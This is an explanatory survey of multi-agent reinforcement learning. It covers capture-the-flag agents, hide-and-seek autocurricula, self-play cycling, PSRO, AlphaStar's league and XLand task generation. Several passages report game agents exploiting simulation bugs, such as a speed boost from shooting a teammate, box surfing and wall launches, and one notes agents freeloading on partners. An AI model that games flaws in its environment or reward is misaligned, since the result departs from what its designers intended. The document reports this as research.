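Teamwork could matter in this test because two players who time their runs well can score twice as often as one. When a player brings a flag home, a new one appears at the far base. Suppose the trip between the bases takes $T$ seconds. A lone runner goes out and back and scores once every $2T$ seconds. Two runners who stay side by side do no better, because only one of them can carry the flag. But if one runner leaves home as the other picks up the flag at the far base, the first reaches the far base just as the second scores and the new flag appears. The pair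 then scores once every $T$ seconds.

The agents seem to have learned something like this relay. The New York Times' *DeepMind Can Now Beat Us at Multiplayer Games, Too* (2019) described agents racing towards the opponents' base when a teammate was about to capture a flag. Jaderberg and colleagues attributed the full agent's higher fetch score to a coordination strategy that the simpler versions didn't learn.

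However, a pair can also score more by getting lost less often. The full agent scored 1.6 times as many flags as the version without the two timescales, and either the relay or better navigation could explain the difference. The scripted bots have access to the whole map, so they should never get lost, but they still scored only 14. Good navigation is therefore not enough for a high score, unless the bots were wasting time on something else, such as guarding a flag that nobody was trying to take. Comparing the pair's score with that of a single agent playing fetch alone would have been a more direct test, but the published results include no such run.

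### What the two timescales contributed

Among the agents trained on the full game, adding the two timescales to the agent's memory produced the largest gain in fetch. Stooke, Dalibard and colleagues (2020) looked at this component more closely in *Perception-Prediction-Reaction Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keeping the FTW training method and replacing only the recurrent part of the network.

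Their design has one slow part and three fast branches. The perception branch receives recent images but nothing from long-term memory, and it passes a summary to the slow part. The prediction branch receives the slow part's long-term memory and the agent's latest actions and rewards, but no new images. The reaction branch receives both the images and the long-term memory, and it chooses what the agent does. All three produce a policy, and training penalizes differences between them:

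$$\text{penalty} = \sum_t \sum_{i<j} D\left(\pi^{(i)}_t, \pi^{(j)}_t\right)$$

$\pi^{(1)}_t$, $\pi^{(2)}_t$ and $\pi^{(3)}_t$ are the three branches' policies at step $t$, and $D$ measures how far apart two policies are. The inner sum covers each pair of branches once. To keep the penalty low, the slow part has to store information that lets the prediction branch select actions without observing the game.

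Against scripted bots at the second-highest skill level, an agent with an ordinary single-speed memory won 50% of its matches. The new structure, which added a slow part, won 62% without the penalty that trained its parts to agree and nearly 90% with it. Adding the slow part helped only a little, and most of the gain came from the penalty. The FTW agent also had a penalty that tied its fast and slow parts together, so its advantage may have depended more on that penalty than on the slow part itself.

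Stooke and colleagues also tested their design on tasks with no teammate. In a memory task, an agent saw an object and later had to choose a different one. The new design scored 65 and the ordinary design 35. On a laser-tag task that mainly required quick reactions, the two designs did equally well. Since better memory helps even agents without teammates, part of the FTW agent's improvement from 23 to 37 flags in fetch may also have had little to do with teamwork.

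### What the network encoded

Jaderberg and colleagues next examined what information about the game the agent's network contained. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They asked each question for five points in time, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, which gave 200 features. For each feature they then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read the answer from the network's internal state $\mathbf{h}$:

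$$P(\text{yes} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

The probe learns the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ from recorded games, while the agent's network stays unchanged. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing scores 50%. When predicting whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the probe scored 91% for the FTW agent and 70% for the self-play agent with Quake's default points.

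During training, information about the agent's own base became readable from its network first, followed by the opponents' base and picking up the flag. Information about tagging and the teammate's situation became readable later. The researchers found a single neuron that was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 games, this information about the teammate was spread across the network, and by about 200,000 games that neuron encoded it.

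None of this information was part of a training target, so the agents picked it up by learning to play. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the agent may not use it to choose actions. The neuron for a teammate holding the flag may also largely reflect the on-screen display of flag status, which the agent could read without keeping track of its teammate. A stronger test would be to change the neuron's activity during a match and see whether the agent treats its teammate differently.

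### From following a teammate to guarding the base

To study behaviour without deciding in advance what to look for, the researchers cut recorded matches into two-second clips. They described each moment of a clip with 56 yes-or-no features, including which room the agent was in, whether it could see its teammate, and where the flags were. A neural network compressed each clip into 128 numbers, and a statistical method sorted the clips into 32 clusters. The researchers examined the clusters and chose names such as "teammate following" and "home base defence", so the purpose these names suggest is a human interpretation.

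Three of the clusters changed markedly over the 450,000 training games. Agents started base camping, or waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, early in training. Following a teammate became very common around the middle of training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

The agents' internal rewards changed over the same period. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large early on but later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. The growth in defence is consistent with the larger penalty. Nobody programmed the agents to stand guard, but the designers had penalised opposing captures, and population-based training then increased that penalty.

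It is less certain why agents came to follow their teammates less often. Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that following fell out of favour as agents learned to cooperate in a more complementary way. That makes sense, since two players in the same corridor leave their flag unguarded. But the published counts are averages of how often an agent showed each behaviour, so we can't tell from them whether one agent stayed home when its teammate attacked, as a complementary division of work would require. One simpler possibility is that agents learned to remember the maze and had less need of a teammate to lead the way.

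The FTW agent behaved most like people after about 200,000 games of training, shortly after it had overtaken strong human players. As training continued, the agents played better and less like people.

According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Is Learning Teamwork by Dominating in Multiplayer Video Games*, the agents also learned to exploit a bug that gave a speed boost when an agent shot its own teammate in the back. None of the 13 rewarded events involves shooting a teammate, so this behaviour is clearly emergent under the code-and-reward test. It also shows that an act that looks hostile can help a team, so appearance is a poor guide to whether a behaviour is cooperative.

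### How two testers beat the agents

The tournament gave people little time to learn how the agents played. In a separate study, DeepMind asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses. The testers played as a team against a fixed pair of FTW agents and, unlike the tournament players, could talk freely. Every match used the same particularly complex map, which the agents had never trained on.

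After six hours of practice, the testers were winning consistently. They had watched the agents and drawn maps of their preferred routes. They then told each other where to go to capture flags while avoiding those routes. The agents still reacted faster, but this helped little because they rarely met the testers.

DeepMind then changed the map for every match, as in training. The testers could no longer find a reliable strategy. Even after 12 hours of practice, they won 25% of matches, drew 6% and lost the rest. The agents' predictable habits were a serious weakness only when opponents had time to study them on one map. IEEE Spectrum pointed out that the testers' success on the fixed map appeared only in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* paper itself.

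This result also indicates that the agents' teamwork was limited because they had no way to agree on anything and, as a fixed pair, did not keep learning from their defeats. The testers could notice a pattern, agree on a plan and change it in the next match.

### Were the agents cooperating?

When the *Science* paper appeared, Mark Riedl, an AI researcher at Georgia Tech, told The New York Times that the agents weren't really collaborating. The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that they were merely responding to events in the game instead of exchanging messages as human players do. MIT Technology Review made the milder claim that the agents did not collaborate as humans do, by communicating. Smithsonian magazine wrote that they also lacked "intentional cooperation". The lack of messages and the lack of intention are separate objections, and the first is weaker.

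DeepMind gave the agents no means of sending messages, so their silence doesn't show what they could have learned. The human players in the tournament couldn't talk either, but few people would say that this stopped human teammates from cooperating. West and Griffin's biological definition of cooperation doesn't require messages, and even bacteria can meet it.

The charge that the agents merely respond to the game is harder to settle, because a teammate is part of the game and helping one could be a response to it. Max Jaderberg answered Riedl with the example of base camping. He said an agent can wait in the opponents' base for a flag to appear only "if it is relying on its teammates". He has a fair point that the agent depends on its teammates, since the flag often reappears because one of them has just captured it. But relying on a teammate is different from helping one. The camping agent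 is much like the robot that waits beside a heavy apple, in that it gains from its partner's work and the team gains as well.

Fetch has the same limitation. In the relay described above, each runner captures a flag every $2T$ seconds, as often as it would alone. Runners who stayed side by side would share one flag every $2T$ seconds, so each would get half as many. A selfish runner would therefore also choose the relay. The agents trained only on fetch scored 44 with rewards just for picking up and capturing flags. If those rewards covered only an agent's own flags, which the preprint leaves unclear, agents with no stake in their partner's success learned to work together very well. The fetch results are therefore good evidence that the agents coordinated, but not that either would give something up for the other.

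Jaderberg and colleagues took the wins by mixed human–agent teams as a sign that the agents could cooperate with unfamiliar teammates. The agents had never played with humans in training, so the wins at least show that their play didn't collapse with an unfamiliar partner. But the agents were much stronger than a typical person, and replacing a weak player with a strong one improves a team even if the new player ignores everyone else. Showing cooperation would require comparing the agent with an equally skilled player who ignored its teammate, which the tournament didn't do.

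Each FTW agent's internal reward included points for its teammate's successes, so an agent that helped its teammate score also earned reward for itself. This helps explain the agents' behavior, but such points are not enough to produce good teamwork. Quake's default scoring gives almost as many points for a teammate's capture as for one's own, yet the self-play agent trained with it managed only 9 flags in fetch. It is unknown whether the points are necessary, because none of DeepMind's simpler versions of the agent removed only these points.

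An early failure suggests that the choice of partners also mattered. When DeepMind trained agents in fixed pairs, Jaderberg told Lu, one could "become a freeloader and just sit in the corner and do nothing". An agent with a strong partner gets points for that partner's captures even if it doesn't contribute. DeepMind responded by mixing the pairs at random and varying the maps. When partners change, an idle agent can't rely on having a strong one, and its rating falls when it is paired with weaker ones.

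On balance, the agents cooperated in the sense that their actions fitted together and made both teammates more successful. They probably also meet the biological definition of cooperation, since training rewarded each agent for its teammate's achievements, but nobody has confirmed this by training agents without that reward. There is no good evidence that they intended to help. Riedl's other remark to The New York Times, that strategy and coordination in Quake are simple, may be the more important criticism. If good teamwork in this game mostly means going where one's teammate isn't, agents can learn it without understanding what the teammate is trying to do.

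### Has anyone reproduced the result?

No independent group appears to have published a reproduction of the full experiment. The scale of the training probably put off many academic groups. Access to the game platform is not the main obstacle, since DeepMind (2016) made it public.

Stooke and colleagues came closest to repeating the original study. They trained new agents with most of its method and again obtained strong players. But Jaderberg and other DeepMind researchers were coauthors, and for capture the flag the paper reported only win rates against scripted bots. They didn't repeat the human tournament, the fetch test or the analysis of behaviour.

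Outside DeepMind, *Sample Factory* (2020) applied a similar method to a different game. Eight agents trained by self-play and population-based training on a single server with four graphics processors, and accumulated about 18 years of simulated play. The best of them won 78, lost 3 and drew 19 of 100 matches against the best agent trained only against scripted bots. This supports the claim that varied, learning opponents produce more robust players, and shows that the method can work with far less hardware. Because the game was not capture the flag, the experiment doesn't test whether guarding a base or following a teammate would emerge again.

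## Why does training against other learners produce new strategies?

An agent that trains alone in a fixed world has nothing left to learn once it has found the best policy. When it trains against other learners, each improvement by one side gives the other a new problem to solve. In a hide-and-seek game built by OpenAI, this led to six rounds of strategy and counter-strategy, some of which surprised the researchers. Agents can also end up cycling through the same strategies, so most successful systems train them against past versions or a varied population as well as the latest opponent. Researchers disagree about how long a single game can keep producing new strategies.

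### The autocurriculum argument

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a player who places black stones on a 19-by-19 board and tries to surround as much territory as possible. A lone player's best strategy is to line the edge of the board, and once the player discovers this, there is nothing more to learn. If a second player adds a white stone after each black one, the game becomes Go, which people have studied for thousands of years. The extra difficulty comes from an opponent who is also improving.

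Suppose agent A learns a policy that beats agent B's current one. B's policy now earns less reward than it used to, so B shifts towards a policy that copes with A. A's policy then earns less, and A has to change again. The resulting sequence of challenges is called an autocurriculum.

The more complex a behaviour is, the less likely an agent is to stumble on it through random trial and error. An autocurriculum can help by breaking the behaviour into steps, each within reach of the last. The agents don't have to set out to explore, because following reward takes them into new situations as their opponents change. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation". Opponents that learn at a similar pace also tend to be about the right strength to learn from, which the capture-the-flag matchmaking was designed to ensure.

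Challenges can also come from inside a group. A group can stop its members from overusing a shared resource by punishing offenders, but this creates a second social dilemma, because each member would prefer that someone else take on the burden of punishing. Leibo and colleagues expected such dilemmas to drive autocurricula too, but the best-known experiments pit one side against another.

### The rules of hide-and-seek

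*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a game between one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Agents could move, drag objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each episode lasted 240 steps, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 40%, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

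After this preparation phase, every hider received +1 at each step when no hider was visible to the seekers, and −1 when any hider was. The seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost reward for going too far outside the play area, but they received no direct reward for using boxes or ramps.

In hide-and-seek, a hider that was out of sight still lost a point whenever a seeker could see a teammate, so helping a teammate hide was worth as much as hiding oneself. Success in this game, as in capture the flag, therefore doesn't show whether agents with separate interests would help each other.

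### Six phases of strategy and counter-strategy

The agents trained by self-play, and their behaviour changed in this order:

| Phase | New behaviour | Episodes of training before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Start of training |
| 2 | Hiders push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers move a ramp to the shelter and climb in | About 100 million |
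| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers use a locked ramp to get on top of a box, then ride the box to the shelter | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building their shelter | Not stated |

The first phase therefore lasted about 25 million episodes, the second 75 million, the third 10 million and the fourth 270 million. There is no figure for the fifth, but the chart in the conference version of the paper (2020) includes the sixth phase and ends at 500 million episodes. The hiders probably countered the ramps so quickly because they had already learned to move and lock objects.

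Agents could ride a box, or "box surf", because the simulation let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the floor. An agent that stood on a box and held on to it could therefore move the box along with itself. Baker and colleagues had expected the ramp defence to be the final phase, and OpenAI wrote that it had not known the environment allowed some of these strategies. A long stretch without new behaviour is therefore weak evidence that agents have found every strategy a game allows.

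The agents found other flaws in the simulation. According to the technology site Packt Hub, hiders exploited the way objects collide to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers learned that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle would launch them into the air. These behaviours are clearly emergent under the code-and-reward test. Shelter building is less clearly emergent, since the designers had supplied boxes, locks and a quiet period to use them.

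Some of the hiders' new behaviour was teamwork. In one version of the game, they had to close off a room, and Baker and colleagues observed them dividing the jobs of blocking the doors and fetching the ramps. When the boxes were far apart, the hiders passed them to one another to finish in time.

To test whether competition was responsible, the researchers also trained agents without opponents and rewarded them for reaching situations they had rarely been in. These agents moved objects around without any apparent purpose and built no shelters. OpenAI also found that agents trained with 8,000 or 16,000 samples per network update never reached the fourth phase in the episodes allotted, while agents trained with larger batches did.

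### Did the skills carry over to other tasks?

Baker and colleagues then trained the hide-and-seek agents further on each of five new tasks. They compared these agents with ones that started from scratch and ones that had first trained on the reward for novelty.

The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the novelty-trained agents and agents that started from scratch on three tasks: finding and locking a box before returning to the start, locking several boxes in a set order, and moving boxes to marked places. They did slightly worse than the novelty-trained agents on a task that required remembering how many objects had gone in each direction. When building a shelter around an object, they learned slightly more slowly than agents that started from scratch but reached the same final score.

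That last result is the most surprising, since these agents had built shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. OpenAI suggested that the network had learned its skills in an entangled form, which made them hard to reuse. A hider that can build a shelter just before the seekers start searching may not have learned shelter building as a separate skill.

### Wrestlers and kickers

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, studied one-on-one contests between simulated bodies, either humanoids with 17 powered joints or four-legged "ants" with eight. The four games were a race to opposite goals, a version of that race in which one agent tries to block the other, sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. Agents generally received +1,000 for a win and −1,000 for a loss.

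An untrained humanoid falls over almost immediately, so it would practically never win by chance. The researchers therefore began with reward shaping for basic skills such as standing and walking, and gradually removed it:

$$r_t = \alpha_t s_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathbb{1}[t=T]\,R$$

Here $s_t$ is the reward for basic movement, and $R$ is the result of the contest, which counts only at the final step $T$. The weight $\alpha_t$ fell from 1 to 0 over roughly the first 10–15% of training.

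The agents learned much more than standing and walking. Wrestlers adopted a stable stance and knocked opponents over with their heads, and in one run an agent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring as its opponent charged. Kickers moved quickly from side to side to mislead the goalkeeper. When the researchers kept the movement reward throughout training, wrestlers just stood near the centre and kickers carried the ball towards the goal. These agents lost clearly to agents that had spent most of training on the contest itself.

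In sumo wrestling, unlike in hide-and-seek, at least one skill transferred well. The researchers exposed a trained sumo agent to simulated wind, which it had never experienced, and compared it with an agent trained alone to walk. At the weakest force tested, the wrestler stayed up for an average of 372 steps and the walker for 179. At the strongest, they lasted 123 and 95. Balance is useful in nearly any physical task, whereas building a shelter depends more on the particular situation.

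### Why self-play can go in circles

A learner can get better at beating its last opponent without getting better overall. If each new version of a rock-paper-scissors player learns only the best reply to the one before, the versions cycle through rock, paper and scissors. Each version beats its predecessor, but version 4 is no better than version 1.

Now suppose each version instead learns the best reply to all earlier versions, counted equally. Game theorists call this fictitious play. If $r$, $p$ and $s$ earlier versions played rock, paper and scissors, the total scores against them are

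$$\text{rock}: s-p, \qquad \text{paper}: r-s, \qquad \text{scissors}: p-r$$

Suppose each new version of a rock-paper-scissors agent plays the move with the most wins minus losses against all earlier versions, and ties go to the move that the latest version didn't play. After version 1 plays rock, the counts of rock, paper and scissors are (1, 0, 0), and paper scores highest, with 1. Paper is still best at (1, 1, 0), so versions 2 and 3 both play it. At (1, 2, 0), paper and scissors tie on 1, so version 4 plays scissors. Versions 5 and 6 do too, which brings the counts to (1, 2, 3). From here, three versions in a row play rock, then three paper, then three scissors, and the pattern repeats.

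The newest version still cycles through the three moves, and an opponent who knows its move can beat it every time. But the whole collection gets steadily harder to beat. After 96 versions, the numbers playing each move are 31, 32 and 33. Against a player who picks one of those versions at random for each game, the best reply gains only 1/96 of a point per game on average.

In most games, unlike rock-paper-scissors, one agent can learn to beat many old versions of its opponent at once. Bansal and colleagues measured how much practice against old versions helps by training simulated sumo wrestlers that differed only in how far back in training their opponents came from. The table shows how often each type won against the other three.

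| Opponents during training | Humanoid win rate | Ant win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 34% |
| Versions from the last 20% of training so far | 40% | 36% |
| Versions from the last half | 63% | 36% |
| All past versions | 35% | 50% |

Training against only the latest version of the opponent worked worst for both the ants and the humanoids. Including versions from the very start of training helped the ants but not the humanoids, probably because an untrained ant is hard to push out of a small ring, while an untrained humanoid falls over by itself and is useless as an opponent.

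Past versions of one agent may share its blind spots, so the researchers also trained three agents in a pool where each could compete against current and past versions of the others. The best humanoid from the pool beat the best one from three independent self-play runs. Pool training made little difference for ants, perhaps because separate runs produced similar ants.

### Policy-space response oracles

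Fictitious play weights all past versions equally, including useless ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that chooses the weights by analysing who beats whom. They called it policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. It works as follows:

1. Each player starts with one policy, which acts at random.
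2. The program plays the existing policies against one another and records the average rewards in a table.
3. From the table it computes a mixture for each player, which gives each policy a probability.
4. For each player, reinforcement learning trains a new policy against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures.
5. The program adds the new policies to the collection, fills in the missing table entries and returns to step 3.

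In step 4, player $i$'s new policy $\pi'_i$ tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{-i}\sim\sigma_{-i}}\left[u_i(\pi'_i,\pi_{-i})\right]$$

where $\sigma_{-i}$ is the other players' mixture and $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected reward. The opponents don't learn during this step, so the moving-target problem temporarily disappears.

One way to choose the mixture is to find a Nash equilibrium of the table, where no player can gain by switching alone to another policy in the table. If both players in rock-paper-scissors start with only rock, the best reply is paper. Once the table contains rock and paper, its equilibrium is always to play paper, and the best reply is scissors. With all three moves in the table, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No reply beats this mixture on average, so the process stops. In the worst case, as here, the method has to add every strategy in the game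 before it stops.

Other choices of mixture turn PSRO into older methods. Putting all the weight on the newest finished policy gives the circular process from the previous section, and equal weights give fictitious play. An equilibrium mixture may leave out weak policies entirely, so the agent never learns how to respond to them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum probability.

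In a two-player laser-tag game, pairs of agents were trained in the ordinary way, then given partners from separate runs of the same experiment. Their combined reward fell by 34% on the smallest map and 72% on the largest, because each agent had adapted to the particular agent it trained with. With a faster, approximate version of the new method, the losses were 5.5% and 15%. Both methods showed almost no loss in an apple-collecting game, where the agents had little need to respond to each other.

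PSRO's table grows quickly as players are added. With ten policies per player, a two-player game requires 100 entries and a four-player game requires 10,000. Training each new policy from scratch is also slow. Researchers are still working on these problems. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the experience needed, while *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate the policies.

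### AlphaStar's league

The largest well-known system of this kind trained AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for one-against-one matches in the strategy game StarCraft II. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, reported that it ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. Its agents first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league, which *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes as having three kinds of member:

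- Main agents play against themselves and everyone else in the league. They are the agents that the designers want to make strong.
- Main exploiters play against current and past main agents, and look for weaknesses in them.
- League exploiters play against the whole league, and look for weaknesses that its members share.

All three types of agent periodically add frozen copies of themselves to the league. When an exploiter adds a copy, the training program can reset the exploiter to the original network that imitates humans, so that it looks for a different weakness next time. An exploiter doesn't need to be a good all-round player. If it discovers a trick that beats the main agent, its frozen copy keeps using that trick until the main agent learns to counter it.

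Main agents play more often against opponents that beat them. For example, suppose the probability of choosing an opponent is proportional to $(1-x)^2$, where $x$ is the agent's win rate against it. An opponent the agent beats half the time has a weight of 0.25, and one it beats 90% of the time has a weight of 0.01, so the agent would play the first opponent 25 times as often as the second. The capture-the-flag system instead favoured evenly matched players, and avoided stronger opponents as much as weaker ones.

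The main agent in a league tries to beat every other agent, whereas PSRO trains against a mixture of opponents chosen using game theory (*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios*, 2023). Training against the whole league takes a lot of computation. When the developers of *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league with fewer resources, training exploiters for the original number of steps took more than ten days between resets, so they had to design other kinds of exploiter.

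AlphaStar's main agents and exploiters both started from training on human games, so its success doesn't show that competition alone can produce good StarCraft strategies.

### Games shaped like spinning tops

Self-play can easily fail in rock-paper-scissors, yet these methods work in Go and StarCraft. To explain this, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level beat one another in cycles. There are few ways to play as badly as possible, a huge number of mediocre styles that counter one another, and few ways to play extremely well.

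"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" estimates how many strategies of middling skill can beat one another in cycles. It does this by counting how much information players can exchange through their moves while either could still win. Two players could use their early moves to exchange identification numbers, look up which of them is supposed to win, and play accordingly. With $n$ bits of information, $2^n$ such strategies can follow any pattern of wins and losses, including one long cycle. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, which is enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, and ten minutes of a game like Quake allows at least 36,000.

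The claim about population size starts from a simplified game whose strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, and cycles occur only within a layer. The layers get larger from the bottom up to the widest one, then get smaller toward the top. At each step, the learner finds a strategy that beats every member of the population and replaces one of them with it. This process is guaranteed to reach the top if the population is at least as large as the lowest layer that any member occupies. If every member starts below the widest layer, the population has to be as large as the widest layer.

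Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that beat the other three. A single agent that learns to beat its last version could cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever. But if the population contains all three, only the fourth move beats every member, so a learner trained to beat them all has to find it. Three copies of rock would not help, because paper beats them all. A second theorem therefore uses clusters instead of strict layers, and guarantees progress whenever the population includes a whole cluster.

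Taken literally, the result requires a population far too large to train for a game like Go. All the strategies in a cycle must be in the same layer, so Go's widest layer has at least $2^{1000}$ members, or about $10^{301}$. AlphaZero reached superhuman strength through self-play, so a population that large is sufficient but evidently not necessary, probably because learners that try to win rarely encounter strategies that exchange code numbers. Czarnecki and colleagues accept that there is no simple way to find the width of a real game, and offer the result as an explanation of why populations help. They also argue that searching ahead or imitating people lets training start higher up, where the top is narrower. Some width may remain even at high skill levels, since researchers later found odd opponents that beat superhuman Go programs.

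The theory assumes two players with exactly opposed interests, and a learner that can always find a strategy that beats the population if one exists. It can apply to two teams if each team counts as a single player, but not to social dilemmas.

The researchers tested this on nine games, sampling about 1,000 players for most of them, from strong players to ones designed to lose. They then simulated learning by repeatedly replacing the oldest member of a population with the weakest player that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles, but above a critical size that varied by game, almost all runs reached the best players. Some artificial games behaved differently, including one in which no population size prevented cycling. The results support the proposed shape, but the simulated learner only picked from a list of existing players, so they don't show whether a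 neural network would find the same path. The StarCraft players also came from AlphaStar's own training, so they may reflect how the league worked as much as the game.

### Does competition run out of new strategies?

In principle, an autocurriculum could continue indefinitely. Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) write in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* that innovation could grow without bound, limited only by the strategies the environment allows and the agents' capacity to learn. The first limit is significant because a simple environment may allow few strategies worth learning.

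Baker and colleagues thought hide-and-seek was unlikely to go beyond its six phases unless someone made the environment more complex. When they reduced the random variation between episodes, fewer phases appeared, and some hiders learned only to run away with a box as a movable shield. Their opponents were still learning, so the smaller variety of situations must have limited the hiders' strategies.

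The spinning-top account also predicts that competition will produce the most variety in the middle of training and less towards the end, because strong players have fewer distinct styles available. In a game as large as Go, though, reaching that end may take a very long time. Leibo and colleagues noted that AlphaGo Zero, a version trained without human games, rediscovered several standard human sequences of moves and later dropped some of them in favour of new ones.

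They were less sure that innovations would build on one another. Agents in an autocurriculum can repeatedly learn and forget the same things, and they suggested that humans escape this through an unusually long cultural memory. A store of past opponents is a crude substitute for that memory because it preserves old challenges, but an agent still has to rediscover any skill it has forgotten.

Recent work has not settled the question. Rosseau and colleagues hypothesized that rewarding agents for the success of genetically similar agents would lead to a continuing arms race, but they tested the reward only in prisoner's dilemmas. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) trained a poker agent against a league and its own past versions, and still added opponents with hand-designed flaws, such as excessive aggression. This shows that competition among good players may not produce some kinds of behaviour that designers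 want an agent to be ready for. It doesn't show that self-play had run out of strong strategies, because the aim was to exploit weak players.

The evidence so far suggests that the environment limits how many new strategies agents can develop. Competition pushes agents to find strategies the environment allows, including some its designers overlooked, but no published experiment appears to show a fixed, simple environment producing new strategies indefinitely.

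## What makes a training regime open-ended, and what does it add?

A training regime is open-ended if it keeps producing behaviour that an observer finds new but can still learn to understand. Designers can pursue this by varying the other players, the world or the goal. The capture-the-flag training varied the players and the maps but kept the same goal. DeepMind's later system, XLand, varied all three, and its agents could play many games they had never encountered. Controlled comparisons indicate that using a wider variety of tasks and choosing them well both improve general skill, but these comparisons did not measure cooperation.

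### Novel and learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) proposed a formal definition in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which in a training run could be the agent's successive policies. An observer studies the artifacts up to time $t$ and then tries to predict the one at a later time $T$. Let $\ell(t,T)$ be the prediction error. The system is novel if

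$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

This means that something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The system is learnable if

$$\forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that seeing more of the history always makes a given later artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system meets both conditions.

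A television showing static fails the first condition. The observer gradually learns how the noise is distributed, and after that no picture is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails the second condition, because earlier channels don't help predict the next one. The self-play learner that cycles through rock, paper and scissors isn't open-ended either, because an observer who has seen the pattern can predict the rest.

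Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. Hughes and colleagues count the training of AlphaGo as open-ended for human players, because it kept producing policies that could beat people who had studied the earlier ones. They call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the definition only up to some time limit. Hide-and-seek, with its six phases, probably belongs in that category. If the definition is read strictly, even a single observation that doesn't improve the predictions would violate it. The paper classifies real systems by argument, without measuring prediction errors.

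### Opponents, worlds and goals

Self-play in Go changes only the opponent, whereas POET, a system from 2019, mainly changes the environment. It pairs each agent in a population with a terrain that gradually mutates, and occasionally moves agents from one terrain to another.

The capture-the-flag agents trained with changing players on generated maps, but population-based training adjusted their internal rewards only to win that one game. The regime was therefore open-ended at most in its opponents and maps, and it did not prepare agents for other goals, such as hiding a flag or building something with it.

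### How XLand generates worlds and games

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) define a task as a world, a goal for each player, and the policies of the other players. The team included Jaderberg and Czarnecki, who had led the capture-the-flag work.

An XLand world is a grid of tiles at different heights, connected by ramps and scattered with movable objects. To get worlds of varying difficulty, the system generated them while training an agent to find an object, and kept those where the agent's chance of success fell within a set range. Later worlds tended to have more complicated layouts.

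Goals combine simple statements about the scene, such as "I am holding the yellow sphere" or "the black cube is on the red floor". Four relations (near, on, see and hold) give 212 basic statements, each of which can be negated. In the games used for testing, a goal had up to three alternatives, each requiring up to three statements to be true at once. A player earns 1 point for every step on which at least one alternative is met. An episode lasts 900 steps, or two minutes. Each player receives its own goal but not the others'.

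To classify two-player games, the researchers listed every combination of true and false statements and calculated

$$\text{cooperativeness} = \frac{\text{combinations that reward both players}}{\text{combinations that reward at least one player}}$$

If one player must hold the yellow sphere and the other must stand near the yellow pyramid, there are four combinations of success and failure. Three reward at least one player and one rewards both, so the game's cooperativeness is 1/3. Cooperativeness is 1 when the players have identical goals and 0 in hide-and-seek. The measure doesn't account for what a player could gain by obstructing the other, so an intermediate value doesn't mean the game is a social dilemma.

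Combining statements at random almost never produces a fully competitive game. The generator therefore starts from a random game and moves it toward a target level of competitiveness and balance through small edits, such as negating a statement or giving one player the opposite of the other's goal.

### Filtering tasks and training in generations

Most of these tasks are too easy or too hard for a given agent to learn from. Before training on a candidate task, the system has the agent play it ten times and has a player that acts at random do the same. It accepts the task only if

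1. the agent rarely achieves a high score,
2. the agent usually beats the random player by some margin, and
3. the random player's average score is low.

In an example from the paper, a task passes if the agent never scores above 450 and beats the random player by more than 2 points in all ten episodes, while the random player averages below 5. A task on which the agent scores about 200 and the random player about 1 would pass. If the agent scored 500 even once, the task would count as too easy. Each agent had its own thresholds, which population-based training adjusted as the agents improved.

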